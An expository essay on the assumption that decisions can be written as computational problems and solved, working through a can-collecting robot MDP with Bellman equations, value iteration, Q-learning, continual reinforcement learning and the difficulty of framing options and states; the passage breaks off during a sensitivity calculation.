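# The assumption that decision problems can be formulated and solved by computers

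## What is assumed when a decision is given to a computer

Reinforcement learning, operations research and much of decision theory assume that someone can write a decision down as a computational problem, and that a machine can then solve it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Operations research is the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. An airline relies on this assumption when it computes its timetable, and so does an engineer who trains a robot by awarding it points.

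The hope of settling questions by calculation is much older than electronic computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Leibniz wrote in 1685 of a method by which people in a dispute could say "Let us calculate" and find out who was right. He expected it to work for metaphysics and ethics as well as mathematics. People would first represent truths by numbers, then calculate the answer. Little came of the plan, but its two steps are worth distinguishing because a machine can calculate correctly with numbers that represent the wrong thing.

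### Two meanings of "decision problem"

For a decision theorist or a psychologist, a decision problem is a situation in which an agent must choose among options, each of which may lead to various outcomes with various probabilities. Accepting or refusing a job is an example. Logicians and computer scientists use the term for a yes-or-no question that they want a mechanical procedure to answer. Their usage translates the German *Entscheidungsproblem*, a word that Heinrich Behmann, a student of the mathematician David Hilbert, probably coined. In a 1921 lecture, Behmann asked for a procedure that would determine, after finitely many steps of calculation, whether any given logical or mathematical statement is correct. Since this problem involves no choice among options, "yes-or-no problem" is a better name for it, and "decision problem" can then refer only to problems of choice.

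A computational problem is a family of inputs, each with the outputs that count as correct. *Heuristic AI*, a Portland State University course page, uses route-finding as an example: the problem is pathfinding, an instance is a map, and a solution is a good route through that map. More exactly, each input consists of a road map with distances, a starting point, and a destination that the roads connect to it, and a correct output is a shortest route between the two places. An instance is one such input, such as the map of a particular town with a house as the starting point and the railway station as the destination.

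An algorithm for the problem is a finite set of mechanical instructions that returns a correct output for every instance and then stops. One algorithm for routes is to list every route that visits no junction twice, add up the distances along each, and keep the shortest. It is slow on a large map, and programmers know much faster ones. But it always stops, because a map with finitely many junctions has finitely many such routes. The corresponding yes-or-no problem asks whether the map contains a route shorter than, say, three kilometres. Someone who can answer that question for any distance can narrow down the length of the shortest route by asking it for different distances, so theorems about yes-or-no problems also have consequences for choices.

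"Mechanical" has a fairly strict meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions: the method consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. The last condition matters most to anyone with a decision to make, because they must make all the judgements before the calculation begins. The traveller has to settle beforehand that distance matters and the pleasantness of the streets does not, that a taxi is out of the question, and how much detail the map should show.

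"Solved" is also ambiguous. According to *Algorithms and Programs*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, an algorithm solves a problem if it gives a correct result for every input. Alan Turing used the same standard in 1936 when he asked for a machine which, "supplied with any one" of the formulae of a logical system, would eventually determine whether that formula is provable (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*). The question would be trivial for one fixed formula, because either a machine that always prints "provable" or one that always prints "not provable" would be right, even if nobody knows which. A proof that no algorithm exists therefore always concerns a family of instances, and it doesn't rule out answering a particular one. A method that answers one instance correctly may still fail on the next.

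### The five claims

Anyone who says that a computer can solve a decision problem is committed to at least five claims:

1. Someone can write down the options, the states that the situation can be in, and the outcomes that may follow.
2. Someone can express the goal as a number, or at least as an ordering of the outcomes from worse to better.
3. An algorithm exists that finds a correct choice from this description.
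4. The algorithm finishes within the time and memory that are available.
5. Where the description lacks facts, such as the chance that an action succeeds, the machine can learn them from data.

The options in a decision can be easy to list even if their values are hard to compare. Someone with a free morning might choose between a walk on the beach and a long breakfast. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses this pair to ask how anyone could measure both experiences on the same scale. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on the possibility that some values cannot be compared at all, in which case the goal would not even provide a way to rank the options.

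A precise goal does not guarantee that an algorithm can achieve it. Suppose an agent is given a formula of first-order logic (the standard logical language of "all", "some", "and" and "not") and must answer "provable" or "not provable", earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula. This result is closely related to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops.

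Where an algorithm does exist, it may require too much computation. A truth table can be used to determine mechanically whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true for every combination of true and false variables. But each further variable doubles the length of the table, and at thirty variables it has more than a billion rows. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) made the same point about chess. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but a program has to replace it with the move that maximises some approximate score, and that move can be far from the one that wins. Chess programs were weak when Simon was writing. They now beat every human player, but they still depend on approximate scores because nobody has computed the best move from the opening position.

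Finally, a decision may be easy to calculate from the facts when nobody can get the facts. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, note that where chance affects the results, a learner must try each action many times to estimate its reward reliably. In a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they mention whether to have lunch and whether to go to graduate school as choices that their framework can represent. People can decide about lunch every day, but most go to graduate school at most once, and those who go do not find out what would have happened otherwise. Conversely, a person may have all the facts and be unable to calculate the answer, as in the textbook's example of someone who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but cannot solve it.

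Simon had his own version of such a list. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, some "problem space", meaning a formal description in which the solver works, can represent the start, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent the possible moves, and fourth, whatever the solver may learn on the way. Fifth, if the problem concerns the outside world, the description reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search. Practicability thus qualifies every other condition on Simon's list, whereas it is a separate claim among the five. His arrangement is in one respect truer to practice, since a set of options too large to search is hardly more useful than one that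 nobody could write down. The advantage of the five claims is that they separate failures with different remedies. For example, a faster computer may help if the algorithm is slow, but not if there is no algorithm.

Simon thought that the world presents almost no well-structured problems, and that problems acquire their structure as someone prepares them for a solver. He still argued that artificial intelligence needed no new kind of concept or technique to deal with ill-structured problems. He answered critics who said that all the real work lies in the preparation by pointing out that, if they were right, only the first in a series of tasks from the same environment would be a problem, because the later ones could reuse its structure. But he granted that much of the effort goes into structuring. This concession matters more than his reply for a person who faces an unfamiliar decision once,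 which is the case where help would be most welcome.

In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) found that people's preferences shift predictably, and sometimes reverse, when the same problem is worded differently. They showed this for hypothetical and real choices about money, and for questions about the loss of human lives. An analyst who writes down the outcomes and then asks people how much they value each may therefore get numbers that depend partly on the analyst's wording.

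### Actions, states and rewards

The plainest statement of the assumption comes from reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals passing between an agent and its environment. Actions represent the agent's choices, states represent the basis for those choices, and rewards define its goal. They apply this to any objective and any kind of sensor, memory and control apparatus.

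This amounts to asserting that someone can write down the options and the states and turn the goal into a number. The algorithms, the computation they require and the learning of missing facts take up most of the rest of the textbook. The textbook qualifies the proposal, adding that the framework "may not be sufficient to represent all decision-learning problems usefully", and one exercise invites students to look for clear exceptions. The word "usefully" is important because almost any task can be made to fit the three signals with enough contrivance, but the fit may not help anyone. The textbook also describes the choice of states and actions as more art than science at present. Its first chapter assumes that some preprocessing system supplies the state, and the design of that system is left almost entirely outside the book. The textbook's methods therefore mostly apply after a problem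 has been formulated.

The reward hypothesis, as Sutton and Barto call it, is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Abel and colleagues observe that researchers often take this hypothesis for granted, and that it frames reinforcement learning much as the Church-Turing thesis frames computer science. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine (Turing's abstract model of a computer) can calculate whatever a person could calculate by rote.

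The Church-Turing thesis and the reward hypothesis play similar roles, but they do not have equal support. The Church-Turing thesis gained credibility because several very different-looking definitions of "calculable by rote" turned out to describe exactly the same functions. The reward hypothesis has no similar evidence behind it, and Abel and colleagues report that it holds only for goals that satisfy certain axioms. The logician Emil Post's early objection to how Church presented his thesis also applies rather well to the reward hypothesis. Post called Church's proposal a working hypothesis, and objected that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". A researcher who defines "goal" as "reward to maximise" could never find a goal that rewards fail to express.

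Abel and colleagues also object to the habit of treating learning as a search that ends once the agent has found the solution. They want researchers to also study agents that never stop adapting. For such agents, "solved" has no obvious meaning, whether for one problem instance or for a family of problems.

### The can-collecting robot

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the terms "agent" and "environment" with a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. Separate components steer the robot and move its gripper, so the agent is only the part that chooses at a high level what to do next. The battery, wheels and gripper belong to the environment because the agent cannot change them at will.

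A state is a description of the situation that contains everything from the past that matters for the future. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. An action is one of the options open to the agent in a state. With a high battery the robot can search for cans or wait for people to bring them; with a low battery it can also go back to its base and recharge. A reward is the number that the agent receives after each action, and the accumulated sum of rewards stands for its goal. Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as letters. With figures in their place, the whole problem fits into one table:

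| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High | 0.8 | 2 |
| High | Search | Low | 0.2 | 2 |
| High | Wait | High | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Low | 0.6 | 2 |
| Low | Search | High, after running flat and a rescue | 0.4 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | High | 1 | 0 |

A table of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards like this one defines a Markov decision process (MDP), provided that the agent can see which state it is in. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything relevant from the past. In the table, a search that starts with a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.8, regardless of how many searches came before. A real battery is unlikely to behave this way, because a robot on its fifth search since the last charge is presumably closer to "low" than one on its first. A designer who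 cared about this difference would need more than two states.

The −3 is also somebody's judgement. Each can counts as 1, so a rescue cancels out three cans, and the table can't show whether that is the right penalty for the trouble to the colleague who has to fetch the robot.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. Two possible actions with a high battery and three with a low one make six policies that always do the same thing in the same state, and there are also policies that choose at random with fixed probabilities. To compare policies, the agent needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards. The discount factor supplies it: this is a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. The discounted sum of the rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on is

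R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The robot's discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose it starts with a high battery and searches three times. The first search leaves the battery high, the second leaves it low, and the battery runs flat during the third. After being rescued, the robot waits for one step. The rewards are 2, 2, −3 and 1, and their discounted sum is 2 + 1.8 − 2.43 + 0.729, or about 2.1. Without a discount factor, the sum of an endless stream of rewards could be infinite, and two policies might both score infinity even though one collected twice as many cans.

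The robot's rewards depend on chance, so a policy has to be judged by an average. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in that state and follows the policy from then on. Under the policy "always wait", the robot earns 1 at every step whatever its battery level, so the value of both states is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

An engineer who knows the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 can give the computer the complete table, and the computer then only has to calculate. If the engineer doesn't know them, the robot has to learn how often a search drains the battery by searching, and it risks needing a rescue each time it searches with a low battery. Sutton and Barto refer to this harder case when they define reinforcement learning as the optimal control of "incompletely-known" MDPs. In both cases the task is to find a policy with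 the highest possible value from each state. The first policy to improve on is "always wait", which has a value of 10.

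## A decision a computer solves completely, and what reinforcement learning builds on it

The can-collecting robot earns 10 if it always waits. To find the most that it can earn, one needs an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s. It says that the value of a state, for an agent that always acts as well as possible, equals the best that a single action can bring, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the state that follows:

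v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here v(s) is the highest achievable value of state s, r(s, a) is the average immediate reward of action a in that state, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all the states that may follow. This is the Bellman optimality equation. For the robot it becomes two equations, one for each battery level:

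v(high) = max { 2 + 0.9 [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)], 1 + 0.9 v(high) }

v(low) = max { 0.9 [0.6 v(low) + 0.4 v(high)], 1 + 0.9 v(low), 0.9 v(high) }

The options are searching and waiting in the first line, and searching, waiting and recharging in the second. The term for searching with a low battery includes no immediate reward because the average reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

### Solving the robot's problem

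We can't solve these as ordinary linear equations without first knowing which action is best, because of the maximum signs. Value iteration avoids this problem by starting with a guess for both values, such as zero, putting it into the right-hand sides, taking the results as a better guess, and repeating. In the table below, the three middle columns show what the robot earns from each action at low battery if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

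| Round | Value of high | Low: search | Low: wait | Low: recharge | Value of low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 4.95 | 2.33 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Limit | 16.95 | 14.34 | 14.73 | 15.25 | 15.25 |

The numbers in each round are the most that the robot can expect to earn with that many steps left. With a high battery, searching is best in every round. With a low battery, the best action depends on how many steps are left. With two steps left the robot should wait twice, for 1 + 0.9 = 1.90, because recharging leaves time for only one search, worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.80. With three steps left it should recharge. Recharging gives up the one can that waiting would have brought, and gains 0.9 times the difference in value between a high and a low battery. That difference is 1 after the first round, which is too little, and 1.72 after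 the second, which is enough. It stays close to 1.7 from then on, so the choice never changes back.

A low discount factor has much the same effect as a short future. If γ were below 5/9, or about 0.56, the robot's best choice at low battery would be to wait, however long it kept running. An engineer who picked 0.5 would get a robot that searches until its battery runs low and then stands still permanently.

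There are only six deterministic policies, so the limit is easy to check. Fixing the policy removes the maximum signs from the equations. If the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, then v(low) = 0.9 v(high). Substituting this gives v(high) = 2 + 0.882 v(high), so v(high) = 2/0.118, or about 16.95.

| At high | At low | Value of high | Value of low |
|---|---|---|---|
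| Search | Recharge | 16.95 | 15.25 |
| Search | Search | 14.38 | 11.25 |
| Search | Wait | 13.57 | 10 |
| Wait | Wait | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | Recharge | 10 | 9 |
| Wait | Search | 10 | 7.83 |

The policy that value iteration picked does best from both battery levels. In the second row, a little surprisingly, a robot that searches until its battery runs flat does better than one that searches and then waits forever. This is because each rescue, though penalized, also gives the robot a full battery.

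### Why the method works for every finite MDP

Checking every policy becomes impractical as problems grow, since twenty states with three actions each already allow about 3.5 billion policies. Value iteration works for any MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, because of a property that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls γ-contraction.

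Suppose two people run value iteration on the same MDP from different guesses, and their values differ by at most d in any state. When they each compute the value of an action, both add the same immediate reward, so their results can differ only in the discounted average of the next states' values, and this differs by at most γd. If no action's value differs by more than γd, neither does the maximum over actions. Each round therefore shrinks the largest difference between their values to at most γ times its previous size.

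The equation therefore cannot have two solutions. An update leaves a solution unchanged, so two solutions that differed by d would still differ by d afterward. Yet the difference after an update is at most γd, so d must be 0. Any starting guess also leads to the solution. If the second person starts at the solution, their guess never changes, and each update brings the first person's guess closer to it. The robot's first guess of zero is wrong by at most 16.95, so after k rounds the error is at most 0.9ᵏ × 16.95, which is below 0.01 after 71 rounds.

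The solution directly gives a policy, which is to take an action that attains the maximum in each state. This policy uses neither randomness nor memory, and no rule that uses them can do better. A rule that randomises between actions earns a weighted average of what they earn, which is never more than the best of them earns. Remembering the past doesn't help either, because the state already contains everything from the past that affects the future. So with k steps left, no rule earns more than the value that value iteration computes in round k, and when k is large, discounting makes anything earned after those steps negligible.

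This completely solves the problem as the table describes it, but the proof would be just as valid if the engineer had mistyped 0.8 as 0.08.

### What the theory takes for granted

An engineer who does not know the probabilities can let the robot learn. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state, as an estimate of what that action earns if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the number part of the way towards what the agent has just observed:

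Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ reward + γ × the largest Q in the next state ]

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the step size α is 1/2 on the first visit. If the robot searches with a high battery, collects 2 and ends up with a low battery, its estimate for searching with a high battery becomes 1. Over many such searches, the battery stays high four times as often as it ends up low, so the probabilities affect the estimate without anybody entering them. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the updates use the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of the MDP but not its transition probabilities. With Q-learning, the engineer can therefore leave the probability column out of the robot's table, but somebody still has to supply the other columns.

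Theorists judge learners by two further measures. Regret is how much less reward a learner collects while learning than the best policy would have collected. Sample complexity is the number of steps a learner must observe before its policy is near-optimal with high probability. Chi and colleagues describe a typical procedure for the second measure, which tries each action in each state N times in a simulator, records how often each next state follows, and computes the best policy for the MDP that has those frequencies as its transition probabilities. That computation is a single line of the procedure and can be done by value iteration.

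All five claims from the previous section appear in this theory, mostly as things that are already in place when a theorem begins.

| Claim | The form it takes in the theory | What lapses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can write down the options, states and outcomes | A finite list of states and actions, with the state containing everything relevant from the past | Q-learning may never settle, or may settle on the wrong values; a fixed policy without chance may no longer be best |
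| Someone can express the goal as a number | A reward for every action in every state | "Optimal", regret and sample complexity lose their definitions, because all of them count reward |
| An algorithm exists | A best policy, which value iteration approaches | Regret and sample complexity have nothing to measure against, unless the theorist picks a weaker standard |
| The algorithm finishes in time | A planning routine that the learner calls as a single step | Bounds on the number of observations still hold, but perhaps nobody can compute the policy they promise |
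| The machine can learn missing facts from data | Observations that all come from the same unchanging process and cover every state and action | Q-learning generally loses its guarantee of convergence; sample-complexity bounds describe a process that no longer exists; low regret against one fixed policy may only mean that both do badly |

Theorists state these conditions openly. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says that solving the Bellman equation directly relies on at least three assumptions that are "rarely true in practice", namely that the probabilities are accurately known, that there is enough computing power, and that the state contains everything relevant. The list does not include the reward, which the textbook treats as defining the agent's task. On that view, the agent cannot be solving the wrong problem, although its designer may have given it the wrong one. *Foundations of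 Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) says that it leaves out environments that change over time and does not systematically treat how much computation is needed. It concentrates on how many interactions a problem requires.

Q-learning can still converge when the state leaves something out. Kara and Yüksel (2023) prove this in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, provided that the step sizes shrink suitably, every combination of perceived state and action keeps recurring, and the long-run averages of costs and next states settle down. It then converges to the solution of a Bellman equation for an MDP made up of those long-run averages, which may not match the real environment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine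 Learning, that the theoretical guarantees "dissolve" when the state is incomplete, which is too strong for convergence.

If the robot's battery weakens from one search to the next, for example, Q-learning will learn an average over fresh and weakened batteries, which is wrong for nearly every individual search. Kara and Yüksel need further conditions to determine whether the resulting policy is any good. They add that in most problems in health, the social sciences and finance, one may not even know whether the problem can be written as an MDP. They call treating it as one anyway a "common practical and reasonable response".

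The guarantee that a simple policy is best fails more easily. Suppose a box pays out for the left button on odd steps and the right button on even steps, and the agent sees nothing that distinguishes the steps. A policy that always presses the same button collects only half the rewards that alternating would. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives examples of this kind for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent sees only signals that depend on the hidden state. In these problems, a policy that changes over time can beat every fixed one, and a policy that randomises can beat every one that doesn't.

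The theory can also hold in some changing environments. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that Q-learning converges in environments that switch among several modes, provided that every combination of state, action and mode recurs infinitely often. Seasons recur in this way, but a merger or a new law usually happens only once.

### The missing agent

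The robot's solution covers cans, batteries and rescues, but not how much the robot can remember or how fast it computes. According to Abel and colleagues, this is true of the field as a whole. They call it the "environment spotlight", the first of the three dogmas in their title. Any researcher can name a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or one of its variants, but there is no standard model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't qualify because it describes one process that might run inside an agent, not agents in general.

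One consequence, they say, is that researchers struggle to state general results about agents with limited resources. This is relevant to the fourth of the five claims. Time and memory are properties of the agent, so a theory that models only the environment has no natural way to include them. It is therefore not surprising that planning is reduced to one line of a procedure.

The second dogma, that learning means finding a solution and then stopping, follows from the theorem about finite MDPs. If a fixed policy is optimal, a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. Abel and colleagues grant that Sutton and Barto take a looser view in their textbook, where an agent always tries to increase its reward and need never reach the maximum. They do not define the adaptation they want researchers to study, and leave open whether regret and sample complexity would still apply to it.

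Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, try to supply the definition from biology. They argue that evolution improves the fit of organisms to their surroundings, which resembles optimising a policy, while also producing new kinds of organism with no objective. Organisms move into new niches to escape competition, they alter their surroundings and so change what counts as fit, and they survive by meeting a minimum standard, with no added benefit from exceeding it. Novelty search programs imitate this by rewarding behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. On this account, adaptation is also a search, but one without an end point. For the same reasons, Hamidi and Deacon doubt that a single reward can represent an organism's goals.

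They describe their proposal as largely conceptual, and it suits a biologist better than an engineer. If the robot's minimum standard is "never run flat", four of the six policies meet it from either battery level, and their values in the high state range from 10 to 16.95. Someone who wants cans collected still has to choose among the four, which requires a measure of how good each one is. Novelty search is more promising where nobody has yet listed the options. It might find a fourth action for the robot, such as waiting beside the coffee machine, which value iteration could never find.

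Hamidi and Deacon also don't think that evolution supplies the missing theory of the agent. Evolution requires things that already copy themselves with variation, so they look to theories of the origin of life to explain how the first agents arose.

### Agents that never stop learning

Research on continual reinforcement learning takes up the objection to stopping. In 2023, Abel and colleagues defined continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the traditional theory is unsuited to such problems because its parts support one another. The MDP guarantees an optimal policy, the optimal policy becomes the goal of learning, the expected sum of rewards measures how close a learner has come, and benchmark tasks that restart repeatedly make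 that sum easy to estimate. A researcher who tries to replace one of these parts finds that the other three depend on it. Unlike the benchmark tasks, the world does not restart, and Bowling and Elelimy remark that their reader can never return to the state before reading their words.

"Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning" proposes describing an environment by a function from the entire history of actions and observations to the probabilities of the next observation. No history ever recurs, so there may not be an optimal policy to find. The paper instead judges an agent by how much more reward it could have expected from each situation it actually reached if it had changed its policy in some systematic way, such as switching to one particular fixed policy. If the average gain from every change on a given list tends to zero, the agent is "hindsight rational" with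 respect to that list.

Bowling and Elelimy admit that this standard does not rank agents, because the scores of two agents that get into different situations are not comparable. This is a serious drawback for anyone choosing between two robots. The new theory still assumes, as the old one did, a finite list of actions, a finite list of possible observations, and a goal that a reward can express. It gives up two of the five claims, the Markov state and the existence of a solution.

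Behdin and colleagues apply the argument to systems already in use. Developers typically train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has dropped. They did this with the programs that won at backgammon, Go and Dota 2, and with those that steered stratospheric balloons. Behdin and colleagues accept that a frozen policy is sometimes right, as with the checkers program that provably plays perfectly. They object to freezing when the best policy can't be reached and a trustworthy reward signal continues after release. In such cases, they say, the world keeps changing because the agent's own actions alter it, outside conditions shift, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered.

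Behdin and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers update it from users' reactions every one and a half to two hours. It came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, in use since 2021, learns from each match and brings in more than $30 million of additional revenue a year. Both sets of figures come from the companies. Behdin and colleagues report no comparison of either system with a policy trained on the same feedback and then frozen, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from continuing to learn and how much from learning from users at all. Cursor's cycle also looks rather like very frequent retraining. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a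 legitimate way to learn, but they object that people, not the agent, usually decide when it happens.

Better controlled evidence comes from small experiments. Behdin and colleagues report, from the 2023 paper that defined the subject, that in an MDP that switches between two or more sets of rules, a Q-learner with a constant step size consistently beat one whose step size shrank to zero. This is because a shrinking step size, which makes Q-learning converge, also makes the learner respond less and less to later changes.

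A frozen policy can still be the best one after the environment changes. Suppose that as the robot's battery ages, a search becomes less likely to leave it high. "Search at high, recharge at low" remains the best policy until that probability has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.11. By then the value of a high battery has dropped from 16.95 to 11.11, and further learning could not recover any of that loss. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a changing world as a series of MDPs and measures the distance between two MDPs by comparing either their optimal values or their optimal policies. For the ageing battery, the values are far apart but the policies are identical, so the robot has no reason to act differently.

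A less noticeable change can do more harm. Suppose the office gets busier and people bring more cans to a waiting robot. Once waiting yields more than about 1.53 cans per step, it is the best action at low battery. The frozen robot never waits, so its rewards stay the same and nobody sees a drop in performance that would prompt them to retrain it. A continual learner would detect the change, but only if it kept trying actions it estimated to be worse, and each such trial loses some reward.

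### What the idealisation has produced

Abel and colleagues explain why the field adopted the assumptions they criticise. Markov models let researchers use Bellman's efficient algorithms, and they then used the mathematics of noisy approximation to prove that methods such as Q-learning converge. Bowling and Elelimy, who want new foundations, list the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go as products of the old ones. A critic can answer that researchers chose problems that suited their methods, since games have fixed rules and can be restarted on demand. Balloons in the stratosphere are a partial counterexample because they have neither advantage, though their developers also relied on long training beforehand.

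Foster and Rakhlin defend the theory by pointing to algorithms that companies now use. Their best example is SquareCB, which turns any prediction method into a method for choosing, by favouring options with high predicted rewards while still trying the others at a controlled rate. Uber, Adyen and Expedia have deployed it or the rule behind it. SquareCB is designed for contextual bandits, problems in which each round has one decision and the choice does not affect the next situation. An online shop choosing which offer to show each new visitor faces roughly this problem. Foster and Rakhlin call the theory for such cases essentially complete, at least for the worst-case questions they ask.

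They claim less for problems that unfold over many steps, which require the Bellman equation. They describe their own account of these problems as the current frontier and say it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice. Modern reinforcement learning relies mainly on policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step in whatever direction increases its reward. Existing guarantees for these methods require data that already cover the relevant states. An engineer who uses them on a robot in a real office therefore has to ensure that coverage for the guarantees to apply.

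## Writing down the options, the states and the outcomes

The robot's problem was easy to solve because its table was already complete. Somebody had decided that the battery has two levels, that a robot with a low battery has three options, and that nothing else in the office matters. Taylor (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that researchers usually start from a finished MDP, whereas a business has to construct one. People first have to judge whether the problem suits reinforcement learning, and then choose the actions, the state variables and the reward.

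In decision theory, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe it in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a decision maker faces a predetermined set of options and must specify the possible states of the world in advance. The theory therefore deals only with what they call "known unknowns". For example, a decision maker may have no idea whether it will rain, but must have listed rain as a possibility.

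### Making the lists

Anyone who writes down a decision problem has to specify the options, what may happen, what the agent will know when it chooses, how far ahead to look, and how much detail to include. A more detailed description may lead to a better choice, but it takes more work to write and more data to fill in.

The list of options should include more than the ones people are already discussing. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker at a fork in the trail, in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. The obvious options are left and right, but the hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, seek higher ground, turn back or ask someone more experienced. No calculation can select an option that is missing from its input. But Taylor warns that a large set of actions slows learning. The size of each action matters too. If the robot's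 options were commands to individual motors, it would have to learn what a search is before it could learn when to search. If "search" is a single action, the robot can't use the fact that most of the cans are in the kitchen.

Omitting a possible event can do more damage than omitting an option, because it can make a good option look worthless. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every listed state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report that researchers almost all agree on discarding dominated options, but this is safe only if the list of states is complete. In Benk and Sokol's story, a computer tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path has no trees, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. Suppose the right path is longer but sheltered. If the states describe only how fast the hiker walks, the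 left path dominates the right one, but neither dominates the other once a storm is added to the list.

The case for a short list of states is that their number doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so twenty facts make more than a million states. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, describe how this affects the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which is still the standard account of rational choice. In Savage's theory, an act is any assignment of consequences to states, and a rational agent can rank all possible acts, including those nobody could perform. With three consequences, there are nine acts to rank if there are two states and 59,049 if there are ten.

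Bossaerts and colleagues also give the example of a shopper who may buy any combination of ten products. There are 1,024 combinations, which form 523,776 pairs to compare. The researchers mistakenly calculate that ranking the combinations could take more than 102 million comparisons, because their formula gives the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are possible. Still, every further product doubles the number of combinations, and a typical American supermarket stocks over 40,000 products.

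The description must also separate what the agent knows when it chooses from what it finds out later. The robot's best policy depends on a gauge that shows whether the battery is low. Recharging is an option only at low battery, so a robot without a gauge could only search or wait. Its best policy would be to search all the time, for a value of 14.38 from a full battery instead of 16.95, so the gauge is worth about 2.6 cans. An analyst who works from old records can easily write a policy that uses facts nobody had when the choice was made, such as how much charge a search turned out to need.

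A description also needs a time horizon and a length for each step. The previous section showed that a robot with two steps left should wait at low battery and not recharge. The length of a step can matter just as much. The table allows one step for recharging. If recharging took three steps, its value at low battery would fall to 9.80, and the best policy would be to keep searching until the battery ran flat, which is worth 11.25 because the table has a rescue restore the full charge within a single step. An odd solution is often the first sign of a bad description, and an engineer who saw this one would probably notice that rescued robots need charging too and correct the row for rescues.

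Suppose a better gauge could divide "low" into "fairly low" and "nearly flat". Each time the battery is low, the two readings are equally likely. A search avoids running the battery flat with probability 0.9 when it is fairly low and 0.3 when it is nearly flat, so the average is still 0.6, as in the table. The robot should now search when its battery is fairly low and recharge when it is nearly flat. This raises the value of a full battery from 16.95 to 17.10, a gain of less than 1%, but the engineer has to estimate two probabilities instead of one, each from about half as many searches. Taylor calls the right level of detail the "Goldilocks Zone" and lists how to find it as an open question.

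### Changing the numbers to see what matters

The engineer may have guessed the 0.6 in the table, or estimated it from a few trials. In a sensitivity test, the engineer changes such a number, solves the problem again, and checks whether the best action stays the same.

Let p be the probability that a search from a low battery doesn't run it flat. The search then brings an average immediate reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. If the robot otherwise follows its best policy, a high battery is worth 16.95 and a low one 15.25, a difference of about 1.695. The value of searching once at low battery is therefore

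5p − 3 + 0.9 (16.95 − 1.695p) ≈ 12.25 + 3.475p

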